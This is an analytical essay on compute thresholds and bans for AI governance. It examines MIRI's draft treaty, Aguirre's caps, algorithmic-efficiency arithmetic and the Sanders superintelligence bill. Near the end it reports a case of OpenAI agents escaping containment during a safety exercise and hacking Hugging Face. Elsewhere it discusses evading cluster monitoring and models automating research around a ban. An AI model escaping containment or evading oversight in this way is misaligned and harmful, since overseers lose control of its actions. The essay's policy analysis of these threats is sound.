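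GPT-4, which was already in wide use, had used about twenty times as much training compute as the moratorium threshold. Minerva, which by Ben Cottier's estimate used an eighth of GPT-4's compute, would also have exceeded that threshold. GPT-3, from 2020, would have fallen between the two thresholds. The pause letter and Yudkowsky had both left existing models alone, but the ban on possession made no exception for older systems, so it would have required OpenAI to delete its main product. Many specialised systems would have fallen below both thresholds. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute according to Aguirre, or near 2 × 10^20 FLOP.

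The treaty's text gives no reason for either number. It describes both as imperfect proxies, requires member states to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review them, and envisions an international agency that would take over adjusting them. It also defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Developers mostly train large models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a lawyer could argue that such a run uses almost no FLOP as the treaty defines them. A conversion rule would close this loophole, but negotiators would have to agree on it.

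Besides setting compute thresholds, the draft bans human-level AI, superintelligence and "other forms of highly dangerous artificial intelligence systems" regardless of how much compute they use. The thresholds were evidently not considered sufficient on their own.

### Safety cases below the cap

Both proposals still rely on certification. The treaty lists the kinds of evidence a developer training between the thresholds might offer: information security, probabilistic risk assessments, predictions of dangerous capabilities, and third-party audits. It does not specify how low the risk must be or how good the predictions must be, so the effective cap could vary by a factor of a thousand. Development stops at 10^21 FLOP if the authorities insist on proof of safety that nobody can supply, and at 10^24 FLOP if they accept well-presented paperwork.

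Aguirre's 2025 plan would also require developers to obtain licences, with tiers based on a system's capability, through safety cases and independent audits. The lowest tier would require developers only to notify the regulator. The highest would require quantitative guarantees of safety, security and controllability before development begins. No developer could give such guarantees for a highly capable general system in 2025, so the highest tier amounts to another cap, which regulators would set by judging capability.

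This seems to be what Aguirre wants. While agencies work out the licensing rules, he would make developers strictly liable for systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, so they would pay for any harm even if no one proved negligence. A developer could avoid this liability by making a safety case, for instance that its system is narrow or passive. He hopes companies will hold off on building full AGI until they can make it controllable. Because the developer has to produce the evidence, the lack of a standard counts against it, and regulators don't have to define safety first.

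Liability could begin sooner than licensing because courts already know how to assess harm after the event. But it works badly for the harm Aguirre fears most, losing control of a superintelligence, because nobody would be in a position to sue afterward. Aguirre's proposal therefore backs liability with a hard cap on training compute.

Aguirre cites *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) for his three reasons, but Heim and Koessler drew a more cautious conclusion from similar premises. They recommended using compute as a filter to identify models that warrant notification, testing and risk assessment, and using the results to inform what precautions a developer must take. They also wanted regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures over time. Mistakes are less serious with a filter than with a cap, because a harmless model above the threshold would only have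 to undergo some testing, whereas a cap would prevent it from being built.

### How fast a fixed cap loosens

Aguirre expected better algorithms, training methods and data to produce considerably more capable systems from the same amount of computation, and he counts this among the benefits that would survive his cap. He also lists as a drawback that the same improvements in algorithms might force the limit down.

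Suppose that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor g each year. A run of C operations after t years is then worth as much as a run of C × g^t operations was at the start. To hold capability at the level that C0 operations bought when the cap began, the limit has to follow

C(t) = C0 / g^t.

How steeply it falls depends on g, and estimates of g have risen. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold a year. In 2024, Anson Ho and other researchers estimated g at about 3 for language models, based on how well successive models predicted text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates it at about 6. The researchers built a statistical model that places AI systems and tests on one scale, so they could compare systems that had never taken the same test. They didn't assume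 in advance how capability depends on time or compute.

Starting from the treaty's 10^24 FLOP, the cap would have to come down as follows.

| Years after the start | Cap if g = 3 | Cap if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 7.7 × 10^20 |

After two years the two estimates differ by a factor of four, so if delegates assume 3 and the truth is 6, developers working at the limit will by then have models that would at first have needed four times the original limit on compute.

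Reviewing the limit only once a year makes the problem slightly worse, because the best lawful model improves by the full factor g before the delegates lower the limit again. To keep capability under the intended ceiling all year, they would have to set each year's limit at 1/g of what the formula gives for the day they meet.

As the limits fall, the sensible rule is to judge each system by the limit in force when its developer trained it. Otherwise, a model trained at 9 × 10^23 FLOP in the first year would be far above the cap two years later, and under the draft treaty its owner could no longer possess it, even though it had become no more capable. The danger threshold would also fall below AlphaFold's compute after two years at either rate, so a program for predicting protein shapes would need safeguards it had not needed before. To apply the rule, inspectors need trustworthy records of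 when each system was trained.

Enforcement is the larger problem. Aguirre's argument for compute depends on big training runs needing expensive clusters that few companies own. He puts the speed of a top-end gaming card of the time at 330 trillion operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, one card would need about 240 years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Eighty cards could reach 2.8 × 10^22, the two-year cap at g = 6, in a month. One card could reach the four-year cap in about ten weeks, if the model fitted in its memory. Hardware also keeps improving, and Aguirre cites a fall of about 30 percent a year in the price of a given amount of computing. A report on AI trends by CNAS, a Washington think tank, combines the two effects and finds that, at the trends it describes, the cost of training a model to a given capability falls about fourfold each year, or a thousandfold in five years.

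A cap that falls fast enough to hold capability constant will therefore eventually apply to machines that people own at home. Aguirre acknowledges this and expects the limits to become harder to maintain. He thinks compute may even become largely irrelevant, in which case governments would need rules based on capability or risk after all.

### Why g is not a constant

In the formula, algorithmic progress continues at a steady rate whatever the law does. There are reasons to think progress would be faster than that, and others to think it would be slower.

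Some improvements pay off mainly in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each token. It might save about 10 percent of the compute at 10^20 FLOP but make a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. If many advances are like this, estimates of g from the largest models overstate how fast a low cap would loosen. The treaty's limit could then fall more slowly than the table suggests, but Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP would still have to fall as fast.

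A cap on the size of a single run does not limit how many chips a company owns. A developer that may not use its chips to train one enormous model can use them for thousands of small experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by experimental compute to the power 0.45. In that model, doubling the compute for experiments, with the same researchers, would speed up progress by about 37 percent. A cap could therefore speed up the software progress that loosens it. Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favours rules that restrict research compute too, and MIRI's later draft treaty goes further and bans much of the research so that its cap does not have to fall.

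AI systems also do a growing share of the research. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 percent of overall AI progress to algorithms, and the rest to larger training runs and spending on data. If that is about right, most of the progress would continue under a fixed cap that stopped training runs from growing.

### Claude models under 10^26 FLOP

Outsiders could not easily judge how closely training compute tracked capability in 2026, because AI companies mostly kept their compute figures secret. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed some of the company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10^26 FLOP, including some that had advanced the frontier, and that many of these had used considerably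 less. He added that outside estimates had typically been too high. The article is mainly about pretraining loss, which OpenAI had proposed measuring instead of compute.

The claim covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, but not models that Anthropic kept to itself or those of other companies. *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026), adds a clarification from Anthropic that the figure includes the training that follows pretraining. The figure is only an upper bound, so a model "under 10^26" might have used 9 × 10^25 or a small fraction of that.

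Replying to the post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that its wording does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models, in its Mythos and Fable lines, used more. He guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that methods developed since could match it with a third of that. If both guesses are right, a cap of 10^26 FLOP would have blocked Fable 5.0 when Anthropic trained it but would allow an equally capable model now. Nesov had earlier guessed about 3 × 10^26 8-bit operations for one of the Opus models and had to lower that after the disclosure, so his figures for Fable may also be too high.

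In September 2024, Aguirre gave the example of a cap at 10^26 FLOP, about five times GPT-4's training compute. By December 2026, a company could have obeyed that cap and still released most of that year's Claude models, including some at the frontier. To hold capability at the level 10^26 FLOP allowed when he wrote, the cap would by then have had to fall to about 8 × 10^24 FLOP at g = 3, or 2 × 10^24 at g = 6. Every model covered by the disclosure used at most a tenth of his 2025 limit of 10^27 FLOP.

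The disclosure is much less informative about the treaty's 10^24, because it gives no lower bound. The next day, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported remarks by Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, that offer a hint. Anthropic had supported 10^26 FLOP as a starting point for SB 53, a Californian law that places duties on developers above that threshold. Since June it had recommended 10^25, and McCandlish expected the change to bring more Claude models under the law. Presumably, then, at least some Claude models were trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. He also said that relying on 10^26 alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the rules.

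Lowering a reporting threshold gives a regulator more models to review, while lowering a cap does not. Epoch AI notes that even with a fixed threshold, the regulator must either handle a growing number of models or raise the threshold. If a legislature uses one number both to trigger reporting and to stop development, its inspectors will ask to raise it every year, even though algorithmic progress means the cap has to fall.

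McCandlish concluded that compute tracks the advance of the frontier less closely than outsiders had assumed, because much of the recent improvement came from algorithms. This refutes the idea that a given number of FLOP will always correspond to the same capability, but it does less damage to the claim that, with methods held fixed, a larger training run produces a better model. According to IT之家, McCandlish also stressed that computing resources remain an important foundation of AI research and development. A cap that moves can use the relationship between run size and model capability, provided that whoever moves it knows how much capability a given number of FLOP currently produces.

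Companies differ in how much capability they get from the same amount of compute. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, the same cap would let it build a more capable model than they could, and a cap based on the average company would be too loose for the most efficient one. A regulator would have to base the cap on the most efficient developer, which has commercial reasons to keep its methods secret.

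The disclosure is also a problem for treaties that rely on finding large clusters. backslashN worried about plans that would let researchers publish algorithms freely on the assumption that anyone able to use them would need a data centre big enough for inspectors to notice. Another commenter thought the main effect would be to shorten the time a pause could last, because secret projects would need less hardware than planners had assumed.

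### Starting low when nobody knows where the danger is

Defenders of compute caps argue that the caps make sense even without a tight link between compute and capability. They accept that a limit on large training runs is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Like Yudkowsky, they would set the limit low at first, because nobody knows where the danger begins, and lower it further as algorithms improve. They would rather slow progress with a limit that is too low than risk human extinction with one that is too high.

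*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds a reason to use compute as the trigger rather than tests of dangerous abilities. Testers can look only for dangers they have thought of, whereas a compute limit also stops systems whose dangers nobody has imagined, before they are built. The argument is strong if dangerous systems need large training runs, but a compute limit doesn't protect against unforeseen dangers in systems trained below it.

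They do use tests, but to decide when to lower the limit. An expert panel would lower it when a model reaches a given score on a broad set of capability tests with less compute than its predecessors needed. This is a practical way to estimate g, and it is easier than certifying safety because the panel only has to know whether models are getting better at ordinary tasks. Al Ramiah and colleagues would keep a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. They also want regulators to be able to act quickly, as the European Commission can by updating the threshold in the AI Act without a full parliamentary vote.

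The size of the margin is where a judgement about safety comes back in. "Conservative" describes a direction, and the proposals in this family range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The formula does at least show what a margin is worth. If the cap never moves, a margin of a factor m lasts

t = ln m / ln g

years before better algorithms have used it up. A tenfold margin lasts about two years at g = 3 and fifteen or sixteen months at g = 6. The whole thousandfold gap between the draft treaty and Aguirre's 2025 cap amounts to between four and six years of algorithmic progress.

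The defenders' reply is therefore a fair argument for using a low cap to gain a few years, but a weaker one for using it as a permanent barrier, because the cap has to keep falling and a low cap reaches ordinary hardware sooner. At g = 6, even without better hardware, the treaty's limit would fall to the level of a single gaming card in about four years, and a limit of 10^27 would do so in nearly eight. The higher limit is easier to enforce for longer, but meanwhile it allows more capable systems that the lower one would have kept out.

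## MIRI's draft treaty: a compute limit with a research ban

In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with commentary, for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would cap a training run at 10^24 FLOP, the same limit as in the 2023 draft treaty, and ban research on algorithms and chips that would weaken that limit over time.

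The authors call their numbers best guesses and concede that governments do not yet have the political will to sign. They wanted a text ready in case world leaders become alarmed and need to negotiate quickly.

### The limits

The draft sets limits on training and on the size of chip clusters.

| What the draft limits | Line | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10^24 FLOP | Nobody may do it |
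| Further training after pretraining, and any training of a model older than the agreement | 10^23 FLOP | Nobody may do it |
| Any training run | 10^22 FLOP | The developer needs approval and must admit inspectors |
| Chips in one cluster | 16 Nvidia H100s, or chips with the same total speed | The owner must keep them in a registered, inspected facility |

The draft sets the lower limit on further training because of models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. No government can recall those copies, so the draft lets people keep running them and forbids only large modifications. The 2023 treaty would have banned possession.

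The draft also closes the loophole in the 2023 treaty's definition of a FLOP. A developer has to count the operations performed or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, so using less precise numbers doesn't shrink the total.

Before starting a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must give the coalition's technical body its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute it will use. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre must both approve the run in writing, after checking that the code uses only methods on a whitelist. This check doesn't require inspectors to judge whether the model will be safe. But the technical body may also halt a run that shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", and no article of the treaty explains what counts as worrisome.

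The technical body can also let some projects exceed 10^24 FLOP. The draft mentions safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and any other activity that the body's director-general deems safe, unless the United States or China vetoes the exception. So even the hard cap includes a small certification rule, with no standard beyond the director-general's judgment.

Article II defines artificial superintelligence as any AI whose cognitive performance is so superhuman that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Inspectors could not safely test for that ability, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. Article XII allows sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes against a state or company if there is credible evidence that it is pursuing superintelligence.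 Because of the presumption, a record of an unauthorised run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would be evidence of that aim, even if the resulting model were harmless.

The technical body proposes changes to the thresholds, and the United States and China, initially the only members of the governing council, can each veto them. Either government can therefore block a looser limit, which the authors consider a strength, but it can also block a tighter one. In an emergency, the director-general can lower a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

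### Braking in fog

The authors would have preferred to limit capability. They chose compute because nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before its developer trains it. By the time tests show that an AI is dangerous, it already exists, and containing it may be impossible. The pause letter's comparison with GPT-4 had the same flaw. With a compute limit, a government can stop a training run before it produces a dangerous system.

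In principle, a regulator could work out how much compute a feared capability requires. Scaling curves predict a model's loss from its compute, but the regulator would still have to translate that loss into an ability, such as doing AI research unaided. The curves also assume fixed algorithms and data, and in 2025 both were improving quickly. The team thought such forecasts might become reliable if a halt stopped that progress. Until then, nobody could say how much compute a superintelligence would need.

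MIRI published the draft and the team's reasons for its numbers on 18 November 2025. The team compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff. A driver who knows the cliff is there should brake hard, even without knowing how far away it is.

The team therefore set the limit below the training compute of models already in use. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. A run at the limit would have cost about a million dollars. The team didn't think even the most advanced models of 2025 were dangerous in the relevant sense, but it thought they might be close. AI companies had begun to say they couldn't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. The team mainly wanted to prevent superintelligence, not to freeze AI at its 2025 level, but it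 set the limit below the frontier because it couldn't tell how much further progress would be safe.

Like Yudkowsky's argument, the fog comparison doesn't yield a specific compute limit. A driver who brakes as hard as possible comes to a halt, but the draft still allows million-dollar training runs. The team chose 10^24 FLOP because people had used models trained with about that much compute without disaster. It acknowledges that it is gambling that nobody can train a superintelligence within that limit using the algorithms and data available before the agreement.

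The comparison also understates the drawbacks of stopping. A driver who stops unnecessarily loses a few minutes, but the halt could last for decades, and the authors list the loss of beneficial AI among its drawbacks. They accept that loss because they consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction intolerable. Someone who puts the chance far lower could agree about the fog and still want AI development to continue slowly.

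The team also set the limit low to leave room for better algorithms, because it imagined the agreement taking effect in one or two years. DeepSeek-R1 used four times the permitted compute. If algorithmic progress is threefold a year, that margin lasts about fifteen months, and if it is sixfold, about nine. In December 2025 the team suggested that the rate for catching up with existing models might be 60-fold, which would use up the margin in four months. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a comparison of eight proposals for international AI agreements, still listed the limit at 10^24 FLOP in July 2026. By December, a developer working at the limit could probably train a model about as capable as DeepSeek-R1. The cap would still have held developers back, because the best models were well ahead of DeepSeek-R1 by then, but most of the margin was gone before any government had signed.

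### Sixteen chips for two years

A limit on total computation is hard to check on a machine that nobody inspects. The draft deals with this by also limiting how fast an uninspected machine can be. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, and the authors assume that a developer achieves half of that in practice. Sixteen of them would then reach the prohibited threshold in

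10^24 / (16 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.5) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 730 days. The same machines would reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, in about a week. The owner of a small cluster could easily break the rule on declaring runs, but would need two years of continuous training to pass the hard cap. The team thought a run of that length would be unprecedented and that somebody might notice it.

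The authors are less confident about finding clusters. They think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The limit of sixteen is therefore well below the size they expect inspectors to find reliably. They chose it partly because sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025 and very few individuals own that many.

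A developer could also spread one training run over many small clusters. The draft treats machines networked to work together as a single cluster, so this would be illegal, but inspectors would have to discover that the clusters were connected. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its team's conference papers describes Robi Rahman's simulation of such training. A developer could exceed even 10^26 FLOP with less than $4 billion of hardware, and lower thresholds for less, by using small groups of chips that don't trigger monitoring. That is expensive, but a determined government could afford it. Rahman's paper concludes that compute limits also need chip tracking, whistleblower programmes and limits on unregistered hardware.

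Better algorithms would weaken the two-year barrier even if everyone obeyed the cluster rule. After two years of threefold annual gains in algorithmic efficiency, sixteen H100s could train a model as capable as the original 10^24 FLOP model in 81 days instead of 730. With sixfold annual gains, it would take about 20 days.

### What the research ban buys, and what it costs

Article VIII is meant to prevent this by restricting research that would significantly increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the compute needed to develop it. It also covers training methods designed to evade monitoring, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The technical body sorts this research into controlled work, which governments monitor, and banned work, which nobody may carry out, fund, teach or publish. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate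 modelling, remains legal as long as it doesn't advance general capabilities.

The authors say they are "not excited" about restricting research but consider it necessary to stop the steady progress that loosens a fixed cap. They also worry about sudden jumps, citing an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, alone cut the necessary compute 7.2-fold, or about two years of ordinary progress. The coalition would have time to lower its thresholds in response to steady progress, but another invention like the transformer might come with little warning.

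If the ban worked perfectly, the factor g in the formula for a falling cap would be 1, and the limit could stay at 10^24 FLOP for as long as the halt lasted. That would solve the main problem with a low compute cap.

In their commentary on the training limits, Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and argue that numerical caps prevent disputes over the interpretation of "qualitative language". But the research ban in Article VIII relies on such language, so someone has to decide which increases in capability are significant, which savings in compute are dramatic, and which research "would materially advance toward ASI".

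Suppose a hospital researcher discovers how to train a diagnostic model on a tenth of the usual data. The draft encourages research on medical diagnosis, but the same method might work for a general-purpose model. The technical body's research division would decide whether the researcher may publish it. The 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions could ignore the purpose of an explosion because both sides could limit its yield, but there is no comparable unit for how far an idea advances AI.

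Soon after publication, a member of the team told a reader that the team had no good answers yet about the details of Article VIII. In effect, the draft leaves a committee to decide how to tell forbidden research from ordinary computer science, a question that troubled earlier critics of a ban on AGI.

The whitelist makes part of the ban easier to check. Inspectors at a declared training run don't have to decide whether a new algorithm is dangerous, because they can reject anything that isn't on the list. Whoever maintains the list makes that judgement instead. But the whitelist applies only above 10^22 FLOP. In a year, one unregistered sixteen-chip cluster could make about 50 runs just below that threshold, or 5,000 runs of 10^20 FLOP, and developers can test many ideas at that scale. The ban would still apply to these experiments, but nobody would inspect them.

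The coalition would therefore have to monitor people as well as machines. Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The authors think this is feasible because they estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. However, they also estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and some of them could work on alternatives to deep learning with ordinary computers.

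The authors cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. It made certain information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen had worked it out. Whether that rule is constitutional remains unsettled. In 1979 the government sued to stop a publisher from revealing how the hydrogen bomb works, and the case could have reached the Supreme Court, but the government dropped it. A ban on publishing and teaching machine learning would affect far more people than the nuclear secrecy rule.

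By mid-2026 the team had worked on how to enforce the ban but not on exactly what to prohibit. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examined more than twenty ways of checking compliance, including international search warrants and reviews of training code, but did not recommend particular restrictions. An automated review would protect trade secrets by having software read a company's code and alert a person only when necessary. Whistleblower protection looked easiest to introduce because it needs no new technology. Scher warned that some of the other mechanisms were not ready and some might prove undesirable.

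The research ban also affects how the halt could end. The agreement has unlimited duration, and its articles set no exit condition. The accompanying paper suggests that restrictions could end once alignment researchers had built up a record over years of solving problems in their field and agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. It suggests that ending the restrictions should also involve strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored development project. One critic objected that banning AI research would slow this alignment work, because researchers learn from experiments on capable models and can use them as assistants. The draft lets researchers study existing models and apply for exceptions. But if the hard problems appear only in more capable systems, as the paper expects, researchers would have to build up their record without access to those systems.

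### Objections to the numbers

MIRI's prohibition begins at 10^24 FLOP, a level at which the main AI laws don't require a notification. The EU's threshold for extra duties is 10^25 and California's is 10^26. Four proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* give a hard limit, and MIRI's is the lowest. Al Ramiah and colleagues would stop at 10^25, and the other two at 10^27. A reader warned the team that governments might dismiss its limit as politically unthinkable because it is so much lower than these, though the reader also suspected that regulators had chosen their own thresholds for political feasibility rather than safety. A member of the team replied that the team had concentrated on the safety analysis and hoped regulators would find it useful. The reply is partly fair, because a reporting threshold isn't evidence of where danger begins, but the team's analysis doesn't establish where it begins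 either.

Another reader argued that people had already trained models with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP without a catastrophe, so the limit could let people own unmonitored clusters of about 64 H100s, even after allowing for a tenfold improvement in algorithms. The reader starts from the largest model that has proved tolerable and allows for some algorithmic progress, while the team wants to stay well below that model in case the next step is fatal.

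Other critics fear that the limit on chips would affect ordinary people. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that something would be lost. It suggests a limit of perhaps eight H100s per person and notes that nine would cost at least $270,000. It argues that a limit that is too low hampers a few people's interesting projects, whereas "erring too high means everyone dies." This is the same argument as with the fog, but it is more persuasive here because a limit that is too low really would do little harm, at least at first.

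A similar dispute arose in 2026 over Plan A, a separate proposal for a deal between the United States and China on AI. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argued that the plan's chip rules would burden factories and data centres but not affect people's laptops. It compared the rules to American controls on drugs such as Xanax, which create extra work for manufacturers and pharmacies but haven't produced a police state. Some readers replied that AI chips differ only in degree from the graphics cards in home computers, which keep getting faster.

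MIRI's draft partly avoids that difficulty by measuring a cluster's total speed. The authors accept that no clear line separates AI chips from others. But graphics cards count towards the total, and by Aguirre's figure for a top-end gaming card, 48 of them are as fast as sixteen H100s. An internet café with fifty good gaming computers might therefore have to register, depending on how an unwritten annex defines an AI chip. The authors say the research ban might also have to cover consumer hardware that is efficient at training AI. In that case the agreement would affect ordinary buyers, because manufacturers could no longer develop some graphics cards.

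A more basic objection is that dangerous AI might need far less compute than anyone can monitor. One reader thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough to build superintelligence. A single H100 running at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic could perform that many operations in 28 hours. The reader concluded that a plan shouldn't depend on enforcing such a limit. The authors' main answer is the research ban, which is meant to keep anyone from discovering such an efficient method. They admit that the agreement would not be robust if a paradigm that needs little compute succeeded. *Is a pause enforceable*, a post introducing *How to Catch a GPU*, suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a size below which training runs are too small to regulate. No threshold will help if dangerous AI can be trained below that size.

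A model trained below the limit can also become more capable by doing more computation while it answers a question. Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that rapid growth in this computation could derail regulation based on training compute. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested the idea against benchmark results in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a fellowship project at MIRI. On a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach the score that models trained with about 10^25 FLOP reached with 111,000. So a developer could make up for having a tenth of the training compute by generating about fourteen times as many tokens. But the gains shrank and eventually stopped as models generated more text, which suggests that this method can't make a model under the cap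 more capable without limit.

Ruiloba Portilla was more worried that developers could use one model's long, expensive answers to train a better model of similar size. The cost of running a standard set of tests at a given level of performance was falling about 73-fold a year, so this training data was getting cheaper to produce. The study found that the conditions for repeatedly improving models this way were in place, but it couldn't show whether companies were already doing so.

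The draft is weakest where existing models can do research themselves. It lets registered data centres run them, and in August 2025 its authors thought this was fairly safe because the models didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. By late 2026 AI systems were doing a growing share of AI research. A data centre that trains nothing could now break Article VIII by having a permitted model search for better training algorithms. To catch this, inspectors would have to judge what the model is working on, which is much harder than checking whether the chips are training a new one. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett, one of the draft's four authors, lists ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, including the spread of hardware, better algorithms and the release of models that can automate AI research. After such a release, lowering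 the limit on new training runs would do little, because the dangerous model would already be in circulation.

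## Banning superintelligence by what it can do

MIRI's draft treaty caps compute because nobody could safely test whether a system is superintelligent. Four weeks before MIRI published it, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, released a much shorter demand to ban superintelligence itself, with no numerical limit. Legislators in the United States and Britain have since proposed similar bans, whose drafters have had to decide what counts as superintelligence.

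### Thirty words

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead. In a paragraph of context above this demand, the statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", and notes that many leading AI companies say they want to build it within the coming decade.

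The signatories included Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, with five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, and religious leaders. The Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000 names on the first day, and its page for the statement later listed 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The institute's own polling found that 64 percent of people agreed with the demand and 5 percent supported the status quo, according to TheZvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

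The 2025 statement's wording probably helped it attract such a varied group of signatories. The pause letter would have stopped projects that companies were about to begin, and critics could dispute whether GPT-4 was the right limit. The 2025 statement would ban something nobody had built. People can sign it whether they think current models are harmless or already doing great damage, and they don't need an opinion on FLOP limits.

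The prohibition also continues unless somebody shows that it should end, whereas the pause would have ended after six months unless somebody extended it. The standard for ending the prohibition, "safely and controllably", is almost the phrase that Russell had said in 2019 would carry no weight in a regulation. But an undefined standard does less harm as a condition for lifting a ban than as a requirement for certification, because the ban stays in force if nobody can say what "safely" means, while a certification rule cannot operate. The scientists would also have to agree that development *will* be safe, which is a forecast about what particular companies will do and more than a finding that safe development is possible. Public support is easier to check because pollsters can measure it, though the statement doesn't specify a percentage.

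The definition gives an inspector little help in recognising a superintelligence, because "significantly" and "essentially all" aren't defined in measurable terms. Read literally, it also doesn't cover a system that outperforms everyone at programming, mathematics and biology but is mediocre at negotiation and judging poetry, although such a system might be dangerous enough to ban.

### The bills of 2026

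Senator Bernie Sanders first used the statement's wording in a draft bill of March 2026, which quotes it among the findings that justify a moratorium on building AI data centres (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). That moratorium would limit an input to AI. On 3 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence itself. They unveiled the text on 23 September, and it is now before the Senate as S. 5493.

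Sanders and Casar's official summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines artificial superintelligence in two ways. The first is a system that shows, or could easily be modified to show, capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" over "a broad range of domains or tasks". The second is any system able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for example by toppling or weakening the US government.

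The first half of this definition sets a far lower line than the 2025 statement. A system has only to match people, not to outperform them significantly, and only over a broad range of tasks, not essentially all of them. That is closer to the usual meaning of AGI, and a prosecutor could argue that the chatbots of 2026 already met it. The introduced text seems to be somewhat narrower. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes it as covering systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. If that paraphrase is accurate, a few changed words decide whether products already on sale are legal. (The word "superintelligence" became even less useful that week, when President Trump announced that he would use it for AI in general, because "artificial" made the technology sound fake.)

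In addition to systems that meet the definition, the bill bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such traits, and having any one of them is enough for a system to be banned. They include the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions.

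Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the sponsors' own press release describes current models as able to hack into computers and automate AI research. If that description is right, the bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies already use. The objection is well founded, because AI could already hack into computers. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders had cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face. The "deceiving humans" trait may be even broader, since it covers a poker program that bluffs. Sponsors who want to halt AI at roughly its present level might accept a ban this broad, but Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

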